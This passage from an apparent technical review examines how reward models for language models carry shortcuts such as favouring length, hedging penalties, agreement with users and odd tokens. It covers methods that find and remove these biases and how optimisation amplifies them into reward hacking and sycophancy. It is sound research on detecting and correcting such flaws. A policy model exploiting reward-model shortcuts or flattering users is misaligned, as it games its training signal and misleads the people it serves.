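The prompt for writing explanations gives examples of possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence, although He and colleagues describe the search as free of predefined categories. These examples closely match three of the six shortcuts, so the evidence that the method finds shortcuts nobody had listed rests mainly on the other three. About a fifth of the training examples also come from datasets built to study reward hacking, including the pairs by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The sample is also small. If RM-Mistral-7B agreed with people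 on 70% of the pairs, only 15 pairs would have been left to explain.

### Deciding that a preference is a mistake

A search like the one by Wang and colleagues will discard a reward model's bias if the judge shares it. This could easily happen with flattery, because the language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges strongly favoured it.

A judge can also penalise something harmless. In one example, a user insists that the rapper Tupac is alive and hiding in Cuba. The original answer is a bare refusal, and the rewritten one adds that a mental health professional might help if the topic is causing distress. In pairs like this, the judge preferred the answer without the suggestion about four times out of five. Some people would find the suggestion patronising, but others would prefer it to a bare refusal. Wang and colleagues read the candidates and removed any they didn't consider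 undesirable, but they used the judge in place of a panel of human raters.

The human labels in *RewardExplainer* avoid relying on a language model's judgments but have a similar weakness. If people and the reward model both favour assertive wording, they will tend to agree on the pairs where that wording affects the preference, and the filter will remove those pairs.

Questions with known answers make it possible to search for biases without relying on anyone's preference for a style. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) use such questions to find biases in language models that act as judges. They start with seven known biases and add one to the wrong answer in each pair. When the judge picks that answer, they ask it to explain its choice, and a second model reads the explanation and names any new bias it detects. They then add the new bias to wrong answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark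 with objective correctness labels. If the judge's error rate rises, they add the bias to the list and repeat the search.

The method produced between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges, including a preference for novel information and one for answers that exactly match the source text. Those counts are probably too high, because Lai and colleagues count a bias whenever the error rate rises, however slightly. Rewriting an answer changes some verdicts by chance, so a rewrite with no systematic effect could still raise the error rate about half the time. A significance test on fresh questions would remove many of these spurious biases. A reward model can't explain its choices, so applying the method to one would require an outside explainer.

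### Searching for failures without describing them

A search can also look directly for responses that get the wrong score. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this by steering a language model as it writes. To find good answers that score too low, they start with a policy that normally writes good answers. At each step, they take the k most likely next tokens, add each one to the text so far, and have the reward model score the result. In simplified form, they choose the token w that minimises

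r(x, text so far + w) − α · log π(w | x, text so far)

The first term steers the answer towards a low score. The second keeps it fluent by penalising unlikely tokens, and α sets how much fluency counts. (The paper prints a plus sign before α, which would favour unlikely tokens unless α were negative.) To find bad answers that score too high, the method starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences and steers it towards high scores. A failure is a new good answer that scores below the original bad one, or a new bad answer that scores above the original good one.

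The method doesn't require guessing which features matter, but it assumes that steering the policy's answers doesn't change whether they are good or bad. A good policy pushed towards low scores might write a worse answer, in which case the low score would be correct. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore had GPT-4 and Gemini check the answers. The method also requires the reward model to score unfinished text, which it wasn't trained to do, and Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that this is theoretically imperfect.

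The researchers compared the search with random edits and with edits based on a list of attributes. The search was better at finding good answers with low scores, but only about as good as the others at finding bad answers with high scores. Bad answers with high scores matter more for reward hacking, because training moves a policy towards whatever scores highly. The researchers also point out that the method finds examples of failures but doesn't explain them. Someone still has to work out what the failures have in common, perhaps by giving them to a language model as in the methods above.

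Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched exhaustively so that they didn't have to choose where to look. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 answers, and those built on Gemma about 256,000.

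A small Gemma-based reward model gave "LOVE" 4.56, one of its highest scores. It gave "blacks" and "pathologist" −9.25, near the bottom among slurs and violent words such as "killers" (−9.31). Nobody would have put "pathologist" on a list of features to test. Christian and colleagues also found low scores for other words that refer to identity groups, and suggest that training against harmful content may be the cause. Such words often appear in abusive text, so a reward model could learn to penalise the words as well as the abuse. The reward models also tended to overvalue common tokens, and their rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer.

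Christian and colleagues' search is exhaustive only for one-token answers to the prompts they tried. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 16 billion possible two-token answers. For longer sequences, they switched to a method that uses the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, but this method can miss shortcuts. The right score for most words also isn't obvious. They compared the rankings with votes from a website where people choose between things that have Wikipedia pages, but those votes cover only some of the vocabulary.

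### How much does a search miss?

Wang and colleagues checked whether refining candidates over several rounds beats proposing them all at once. They gave each version of the search 320 candidates, spread over five rounds, three rounds or one. To compare the results, they added up the strengths of the biases found, but gave less credit for near-duplicates:

total = Σ R(Aᵢ) · (1 − greatest similarity to a stronger bias already counted)

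Two biases with strengths of 2.0 and 1.5 would together score 3.2 if their descriptions had a similarity of 0.2, but only 2.15 if the similarity were 0.9. Five rounds did best and one round did worst, fairly consistently across the six topics where any bias survived. The researchers ran each version only once because of the cost, and they say firm conclusions would need more runs.

Comparing two searches doesn't show how much both of them miss. To measure that, a tester has to know what is there to find, and the simplest way is to plant a bias. The tester adds a fixed bonus b to the reward model's score whenever a response has a chosen feature, then runs the search without revealing the feature. Recall is the share of planted biases that the search finds. (Researchers also use planted biases to see whether a policy learns to exploit them.)

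Wang and colleagues planted three shortcuts: openings such as "Sure", section headings and bulleted lists. They added random noise to the scores to stand in for everything else that affects them. The language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus for having it. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the feature.

The success with very noisy scores is suspicious, as Wang and colleagues recognise. It suggests that the language model doesn't rely only on the scores. Headings and lists are obvious features to mention when comparing chatbot answers, so the language model might propose them even with no bonus. Running the test with b set to zero would show how often that happens, and planting more unusual features would make the test harder. Each condition also had only ten trials, and eight successes out of ten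 would be compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%.

The experiment covered only the first step, before any refinement. That step can't easily find features missing from the sampled answers, and almost none of those answers had triple spaces or ended with "Hope this helps!" Refinement may be most useful for finding such features, though a policy that never produces them may never learn to exploit them.

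The triple spaces provide a rough test of the whole search. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of triple spaces on all 20 topics, and the reward model clearly favoured them in 11. As far as the published list shows, the search had found them in only one of those 11. In five of the other ten, it had reported no biases, even though triple spaces raised the score by as much as 1.43 and the judge would almost certainly have disliked them there too.

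A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no unlisted shortcuts. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of bias exists, and the search has a recall of 60% for that kind. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

With a recall of 95%, it would fall to about 5%. The calculation ignores false alarms and requires the recall for the kind of bias in question. High recall for bulleted lists wouldn't justify much confidence that a reward model has no preference as odd as the one for triple spaces.

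## What can a reward model's internal activations show?

A tester who has a reward model's weights can look at the calculation between the text and the score. Most reward models are language models with a different last step. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the activation vector h, which has 4,096 entries in the Skywork model that Nadaf studied. The last step, called the reward head, multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

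score = w·h + b

Because this step is linear, moving h one unit in a direction p changes the score by exactly w·p. A tester who finds a direction p that tracks length can therefore calculate whether the reward head responds to it. If p is at right angles to w, the model represents length at that point but doesn't use it in the score.

### Building a direction and removing it

Fein and colleagues build their activation probe for length from h at the last token of each response. They take the difference between the averages for verbose and concise correct answers and scale it to length 1:

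p = (mean h₊ − mean h₋) / ‖mean h₊ − mean h₋‖

They then remove the direction by subtracting each response's component along it, an operation called null-space projection:

h_null = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α to 1 removes everything along p. The score changes by −α(p·h)(w·p), so removing the direction has no effect on the score if the reward head wasn't using it. To remove several directions, the researchers first make them perpendicular to one another, which avoids subtracting any shared part twice.

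Suppose h has only two entries, w = (2, 1) and b = 0. The average activation is (2, 1) for concise correct answers and (5, 5) for verbose ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p = (0.6, 0.8). The average scores are 5 and 15, a bonus of 10 for verbosity. Removing the component along p makes both average scores 1.

A concise right answer at (4, 1) scores 9, and a padded wrong one at (4, 5) scores 13. Removing p changes these scores to 2.6 and 0.2, so the right answer now scores higher. But the removal also shrinks the gap between the answer at (4, 1) and a lower-scoring concise answer at (3, 1), from 2 to 0.8. If that gap reflected quality, the reward model has lost more than half of its response to that difference in quality.

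The bonus of 10 equals the length of the difference, 5, times w·p, which is 2. This relationship always holds for a linear head, so comparing p with w only restates the average score gap for the pairs used to build p. An activation probe is more informative when a tester removes its direction from the activations or applies the probe to different responses.

### What removal does to length, hedging and position

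The table shows three of Fein and colleagues' measurements before and after they removed directions. The first column is for the length direction, the second for the hedging direction, and the third for several directions removed together.

| Reward model | Padded right answer beats wrong one | Loss from hedging the right answer | RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 points | 26.4% → 25.6% |
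| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 points | 69.8% → 68.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 points | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 points | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 points | 89.4% → 88.9% |

Removing the length direction lowered the DeBERTa-based model's accuracy on padded answers to about the level of its accuracy on concise ones. For three of the newer models, which padding had made less accurate, it restored much of the lost accuracy. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. The recovery doesn't show whether the three models penalise length or misjudge long solutions, because raising the scores of all long answers would help in either case.

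The hedging result is more informative because it shows that a large penalty for hedging had hidden a weaker, more sensible preference. On MMLU questions, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version almost every time. With the hedging direction removed, it scored the direct version higher on 65% of the questions it got right and 34% of those it got wrong.

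The direction was built and tested with the same hedging phrase, so part of this success could be specific to that wording. On RewardBench 2, removing the direction changed which response the models preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain (3.29 versus 2.40 on a ten-point scale). The direction therefore covers more than that one phrase, though the difference in ratings is modest.

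The results for position are the least consistent of the three. In the multiple-choice test on GSM8K, removing it cut the spread in the DeBERTa-based model's accuracy from 27.7 points to 4.3, but made no significant difference to Skywork-Qwen-0.6B or Skywork-Llama-8B on any of the four datasets.

Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before removal and between 69.3% and 70.1% after it. Fein and colleagues show statistically that the loss is under 5 points. That is a wide margin, because about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. The measured losses are much smaller, but the mean includes the DeBERTa-based model, whose accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall on a test where the usual task is to pick the best of four answers.

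Accuracy also does not reflect changes in the scale of the rewards. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2 but changed accuracy by 0.1 points. A developer who made this edit would therefore have to choose a new β for reinforcement learning.

### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues built a direction for agreement from responses that gave the user's suggested answer and responses that gave a different one. The table shows their results averaged over four datasets, with each dataset weighted equally. The first column covers questions the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, and the second covers questions it got wrong.

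| Reward model | Gives in to a wrong suggestion | Accepts a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

Every model lost more of its useful agreement than of its harmful agreement. AllenAI-Llama-8B was the most extreme, keeping nearly all of its harmful agreement and losing most of its useful agreement. On GSM8K, it agreed with wrong suggestions 89% of the time after the direction was removed, up from 76%. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes that the edit introduced. Scoring the same questions with the edited model, but without any suggestion, would show how many.

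### Two kinds of bias, or one limited method?

Fein and colleagues divide biases into a low-complexity group (length, hedging and position), which a linear edit can reduce, and a high-complexity group (agreement and sensitivity to a particular model's writing style), which is harder to reduce this way. The difference may come from how reward models store these features or from what the researchers required each edit to do.

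The goal for length was to make the model stop responding to it. The goal for agreement was conditional, because the model had to stop agreeing with wrong suggestions and keep agreeing with right ones. A direction for agreement in general can't distinguish these cases, however simply the model stores it. But the goal for hedging was also conditional, and removing the hedging direction left a preference that depended on whether the model knew the answer. The harder goal therefore doesn't fully explain the poor result for agreement.

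In a second experiment, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell two groups of activations apart, removed the direction it found, and trained another. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For length, AUC was 0.84 to 1.00 before removal and 0.51 to 0.77 after. For agreement, it was only 0.49 to 0.77 before removal.

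But these classifiers had different tasks. The length classifier separated verbose answers from concise ones, while the agreement classifier separated agreement with a right suggestion from agreement with a wrong one. An equivalent task for length would be separating useful detail from padding, which might be just as hard. The figures for the other features don't separate clearly into the two groups either. Writing style fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, and position fell from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54. Style is in the resistant group and position is in the removable one, even though their starting ranges overlap.

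The low AUC for agreement matters because this type of reward head is a linear function of h. If no direction in h separates justified from unjustified agreement, no choice of w can reward one and not the other, and a repair would have to change the layers before the head. The best separation, an AUC of 0.77, was in Skywork-Qwen-8B, which was also the model least misled by wrong suggestions. A nonlinear classifier, or one trained on more data, might separate the two better.

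Fein and colleagues present their division as empirical and don't claim that the first group is strictly linear. It is safest to treat the division as a record of where a simple edit worked on five models.

### Contribution to the score and effect on it

The activation vector is a sum. Each layer of the network adds two outputs to a running total, one from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from an MLP, which processes each token separately. The score therefore splits into parts:

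score = w·h_embed + Σ (w·attention_ℓ + w·MLP_ℓ) + b

Here h_embed is the starting value, and the sum runs over the layers ℓ. Models also rescale the total before the head, and Nadaf treats this rescaling as part of w. A model with 32 layers has 64 such outputs, and reward-lens calculates how much each contributes to the gap between a preferred and a rejected response, which is called attribution.

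Activation patching tests whether the components with the largest contributions produce the preference. It replaces one component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, runs the rest of the network, and records the change in score. On a helpfulness pair, the Skywork model's last three MLPs made the largest contributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9, but replacing them had almost no effect on the score, while replacing the first MLP changed it by 30.3.

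Across the 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution size and patching effect size averaged −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. A large contribution therefore doesn't show that a component causes a bias, or that disabling it would remove the bias, since other layers may compensate when a late layer fails. An early layer with a small contribution can still matter a great deal because later layers build on its output.

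The averages don't show that the two measures usually conflict, because each covers only three correlations (for helpfulness, correctness and safety), and each correlation comes from a single pair of responses. The correlations range from −0.445 to +0.125. ArmoRM also has no single w. It combines 19 sets of weights in proportions that depend on the prompt, so Nadaf used their average.

Patching can also mislead. If the replacement only made the preferred response look like the rejected one, the score would change by the gap between their scores, which averages 6.4 for this model's helpfulness pairs. A change of 30.3 suggests that the replacement disrupted the calculation. The method copies activations position by position, but the two responses have different words at those positions, so the first layers may pass on a mixture that no real text would produce.

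None of this is a problem for removing a direction from h itself, because only the linear head comes after h. No later layer can compensate for the removal, so the direction's contribution to the reward equals the effect of removing it.

A direction may also fail to represent the concept it is named after. Nadaf built directions for six concepts and measured the cosine of each with the Skywork model's w (1 would mean the same direction, and 0 a right angle). The cosine was 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging. Since these are opposites, both directions probably contain something else that the model rewards, perhaps fuller answers. Agreement had the highest cosine, 0.34, yet the same model strongly penalised sycophancy in the library's behavioural test. That test used only two pairs, so either result could be the misleading one.

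Nadaf also added each direction to the activations in varying amounts, and the score rose linearly with the amount added. The slope was 2.8 to 2.9 times the cosine for all six concepts, which is about what the formula for a linear head predicts. This linear increase is therefore not independent evidence that the directions capture the concepts.

### Editing the head from the model's own mistakes

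HARVE, the repair method that Liu, Bo and colleagues tested on RewardHackBench, builds directions from pairs that fooled the reward model. For each model, they chose the three or four legal subcategories with the worst results. In each one, they took the training pairs where the flawed response had scored higher, averaged the difference in h between the flawed and the sound response, and scaled it to length 1. They then edited the head:

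w_new = w − αPw

The matrix P projects onto the space spanned by those directions. At α = 1, the edit is equivalent to null-space projection, because removing a direction from w gives the same scores as removing it from every h. The edit needs no training and adds no computation when the model is used.

On held-out pairs from the chosen subcategories, the eight models' average rate of preferring the sound response rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs, mixed five to one with general preference data, raised it to 69.6%. These averages come from the paper's detailed results, which differ from its text in two places. The text reports a gain of 21.1 points instead of 24.0. It also reports that all eight models improved on the other subcategories, but in the detailed results three of them lost between 0.4 and 1.9 points.

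The gain is large for so little data. Each legal subcategory has about 20 training pairs, and only those that fooled the model are used, so many directions probably come from fewer than ten pairs. However, the held-out pairs are matched for topic and method of construction. GPT-5-mini also wrote all of the flawed legal responses, so the directions could include traces of its rewriting.

Liu, Bo and colleagues report that using only the fooled pairs raises the average cosine between the direction and w from −0.05 to 0.24, and take this as a sign that these pairs isolate what the model rewards. But a pair counts as fooled only if w·(h_flawed − h_sound) is positive, so the average difference over such pairs must have a positive cosine with w, whatever the pairs have in common.

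They also split each direction into a part related to writing style and the rest. Removing the style part lowered accuracy on the chosen subcategories by 0.8 points on average, removing the rest raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the parts interact. But removing both parts can change accuracy by more than the sum of the separate changes even when their effects on the score add up. For example, if a flawed response leads by 1.0 and each of two edits cuts the lead by 0.6, neither edit alone changes the winner, but both together do.

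The edits used values of α between 1.1 and 2.5. An α of 1 makes the model ignore a direction, and higher values reverse its response. At 2.5, a feature that used to add one point subtracts 1.5. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, the test of general ability, average accuracy rose from 56.4% to 61.7%. RM-Mistral-7B, with α at 2.5, gained the most, going from 44.4% to 65.1%. However, a model that had started to penalise elaborate answers would also do better on these comparisons. The researchers also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so the test wasn't fully independent.

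*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* shows that results on the hard comparisons alone can be misleading. In its experiments, Huang and colleagues' length correction raised the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard comparisons but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy ones, because the correction had replaced the model's length bias with the opposite bias. Testing the HARVE models on the easy comparisons would show whether the same thing happened to them.

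### Changing individual units

The main method in that paper, CIRM, changes individual units inside the network and leaves the head unchanged. It ranks every unit by its activation's correlation with each of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and word overlap with the prompt. It then fixes the units with the highest and lowest correlations at their median values, so they no longer vary with the response. The number of units, chosen by a search on 500 RewardBench items, was 1.7% of all units in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, and 0.085% in FsfairX.

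Most of the selected units are in the early layers. Most of those selected for length belong to the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens to draw on. This fits the idea that networks register surface features early, but a correlation can't show that the scores depend on these units, so the effect of fixing them is better evidence.

That effect was small. Accuracy on the rest of RewardBench rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX, a gain of three or four items each. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, GRM gained 1.9 points and FsfairX lost 0.8. When the models labelled new preference data, GRM chose the response with more exclamation marks in 61.9% of pairs, down from 67.6%, and its preference for length fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, while FsfairX's preferences hardly changed.

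The paper emphasises that CIRM avoids the trade-offs of other corrections, but for FsfairX this is mostly because CIRM changes so little. The two models had very different numbers of fixed units, so it is unclear whether the method works poorly on FsfairX or just needed to be applied more strongly. CIRM may also have had little effect because it measures units only at the last token, while information about length may still reach the score through earlier tokens.

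### What internal access adds

With access to a reward model's internal activations, a tester can remove a shortcut without retraining and see what else changes. After finding a penalty for hedging, for example, the tester can remove the corresponding direction from the activations and run the same test suite again. This method revealed the sensible preference behind Skywork-Llama-8B's hedging penalty. The tester can also check whether the final activations contain the distinction that a repair would need, such as between justified and unjustified agreement.

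Finding and removing a direction still depends on behavioural tests. Someone has to build the pairs that define the direction, and removing it also makes the reward model less sensitive to anything else that differed within the pairs. The tester then needs separate pairs to find out what the edit did.

Outsiders can't apply any of these methods to a reward model they can reach only through an API that returns scores, because they can't see h or w. Only the company that runs the model, or an auditor with access to its weights, could apply them. Directions found in an open model can't be used instead, because each model has its own internal coordinates.

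Someone without access to a reward model's activations can still correct its scores. One of the comparison methods in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character in the response. It raised FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench from 86.7% to 89.7%, a much larger gain than CIRM's, but lowered accuracy on the easy RM-Bench comparisons by 6 points. An API user could apply the same penalty if behavioural tests had first shown that the model favours longer responses.

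## How does optimisation turn a small preference into a large failure?

A reward model that adds a tenth of a point for a longer answer will still rank most pairs correctly, but accepting that bias could be a mistake once a policy is optimised against the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues.

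### A larger reward model in place of people

Measuring the true reward throughout many training runs would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, as the true reward. They used 90,000 of its choices between pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

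The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the researchers fitted these curves:

best-of-N: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly it wears off. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving b doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

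For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N, provided that no two responses tie:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives a KL of 0.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 4, 3.2 at N = 64, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. Each doubling of N adds less than 0.7 nats, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the reference policy even with very many samples. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to reach the same gold score, so KL can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods.

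Penalising KL during training did not improve this trade-off. Runs with a penalty followed the same curve of gold score against KL but stopped earlier along it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Policy size also made little difference. With the same small proxy, a 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at nearly the same KL as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

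The experiment ignores any difference between the gold model's scores and human preferences. One prompt in the paper asks, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A person would almost certainly have preferred the sponge. If the gold model shares a proxy's mistakes, some over-optimisation appears as improvement on the gold curve. Shared mistakes are more likely because all the models are built on GPT-3.

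### Why random error doesn't explain the fall

Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected gain in true reward is

gain in proxy × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward. The true reward never falls, so this kind of noise can't explain the downturn.

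Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses that lie outside the range of the proxy's training data. In their example, a proxy trained on answers where greater length always went with higher quality learns to reward length, and continues to do so beyond the point where extra words help. They didn't test this explanation directly, but in other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

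### A bonus of 0.1 and a shift of two standard deviations

As the first section showed, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(score/β). When β is small, even a small bonus in the score can make a response much more likely.

Let φ be the length of a response, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and assume that it follows a normal distribution. The reward model adds 0.1 for each standard deviation. Ignoring constants, the new distribution of length is

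exp(−φ²/2) · exp(0.1φ/β) ∝ exp(−(φ − 0.1/β)²/2)

This is the same bell curve with its centre moved from 0 to 0.1/β. With β at 0.05, the centre moves by 2 standard deviations. If the reference policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the optimised policy's answers average 300, a length that only about 2% of the original answers reached. Halving β again would raise the average to 400 words.

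A test of pairwise accuracy could easily miss this bonus. If two answers differ by one standard deviation in length and nothing else, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap of 0.1 into a 52.5% chance that people prefer the longer one. If a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one, a wrong answer can win only by being more than 10 standard deviations longer, so the reward model would rank practically every pair of right and wrong answers correctly.

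A correct answer adds ten times as much reward as an extra standard deviation of length, so correctness matters more in training at first, but its effect has a ceiling. With β at 0.05, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the policy can answer the question at all, nearly every answer is then correct, and lowering β further can only make the answers longer. Training also only lengthens the answers if the policy never finds the correct one, because its responses then don't differ in correctness. A small preference is therefore most dangerous on prompts where training can do little or nothing to improve correctness.

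Best-of-N behaves differently because it uses only the ranking of the scores. If other qualities also add normally distributed variation to the scores, with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-64 shifts length by only about 0.23 standard deviations. But if the 64 responses are equally good in every other respect, length alone determines which one is chosen, and the shift is about 2.3 standard deviations.

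Longer answers aren't necessarily worse, so the shift does harm only if quality eventually falls with length. Suppose that the true value of length is 0.1φ − 0.05φ². For answers of average length, the reward model's bonus of 0.1 is then exactly right. But the optimised policy's average true reward, compared with the reference policy's, changes by

0.1m − 0.05m², where m = 0.1/β

True reward rises by 0.05 when β is 0.1, returns to its starting level when β is 0.05, and falls by 0.4 when β is 0.025. For this shift, KL is m²/2, so plotting true reward against the square root of KL gives a parabola, the shape that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-N. The match is only suggestive, because this invented example uses training under a KL penalty instead of best-of-N. The example does show that a reward model can be right about small changes in length and still cause over-optimisation.

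### When more optimisation reverses the direction

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generalise this calculation to any measurable feature g. With β written as a price (their β is its inverse), the change in the feature's average is

change in g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

The covariance and the average are over the reference policy's responses to one prompt. When β is large, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. In the length example, this gives 0.1/0.05 = 2, which is the exact value.

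How much optimisation changes a feature depends on both the reward model and how much the reference policy's responses vary. A feature that earns no reward can also change if it correlates with one that does.

The formula also shows why a probe that reports only the average score gap can predict the wrong direction of change. For example, half of a policy's responses to a prompt might agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. All the corrections score 1. Of the agreeing responses, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3, perhaps because they are unusually warm and fluent. Corrections therefore score 0.97 points higher on average. With β at 1, training lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 30%. With β at 0.25, training raises it to 97%, because the exponential gives far more weight to the few responses that score 3.

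Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user had a mistaken belief. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Open reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selected agreeing responses more often on these prompts and less often on the others.

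The candidates for best-of-N came from a different model than the responses used to measure the gap, so the prediction carried over from one policy to another. But the prediction covered only the direction of the change across groups of prompts, not its size on a particular prompt. The responses used to measure the gap also came from a model explicitly instructed to agree or disagree, which may make the agreeing and disagreeing responses more distinct than a policy's ordinary answers.

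### When a KL penalty fails

Developers use a KL penalty partly to limit the damage from scoring errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail to do this when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

For example, suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t². A policy could match the reference policy 99% of the time and spend the other 1% on responses with errors above 1,000. This would raise its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.08 nats. If it instead gave a response with an error above a million once in every 100,000 responses, its score would rise by at least as much, with a KL divergence below 0.0002 nats. The proxy reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the policy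 stays almost identical to the reference policy and is no more useful.

If the errors are instead light-tailed, with the probability of a large error falling as e^(−t), the 1% policy has a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering β far enough raises the true reward above any given level.

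The result for heavy tails shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. The result for light tails assumes that the reward model's error is independent of quality, and shortcuts tend to violate this assumption. In the length example, the error increases as long answers get worse. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice.

They also tested two open reward models. One scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Tests on random token strings gave one ambiguous result and one that looked light-tailed. They then used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so it was not an efficient way to exploit the reward model. This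 is reassuring for these two models, but a sample of 16,000 can't reveal much about errors that occur once in a million responses. A bounded score can also be wrong, for example when a reward model consistently overrates padding.

### What best-of-N selects from the top of the ranking

For best-of-N, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse whether the true reward will fall and at what N. They rank a policy's responses to a prompt by score and give each one a quantile u, the share of responses that score no higher. Q(u) is the average true reward of responses at that quantile. The expected true reward of the winner is then

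V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

The winner lies below quantile u only if all N responses do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating this gives the weight N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this weight over the winners gives the KL formula above. As N grows, the weight moves towards the top of the ranking. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% about 47% of the time.

Gui and colleagues credit earlier work for this identity and use it to prove that V(N) can't change direction more often than Q(u) does. If higher-scoring responses are never worse on average, increasing N never lowers V(N). If V(N) falls, Q(u) must fall somewhere, and if V(N) rises and then declines for good, Q(u) must fall among the highest-scoring responses.

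A small defect at the top of a reward model's ranking is enough to cause a large failure. Suppose 50% of the responses in the bottom 90% of the ranking are correct, 80% between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and only 20% in the top 1%.

| N | 1 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected responses that are correct | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.5% | 51.5% | 24.6% |

A developer who stopped at 16 samples would see steady improvement. At 64 samples, selection is slightly worse than picking a response at random, and at 256 it is much worse. The defect affects one response in a hundred, so a random sample of 200 responses would contain about two defective ones.

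### How the shape of the errors matters

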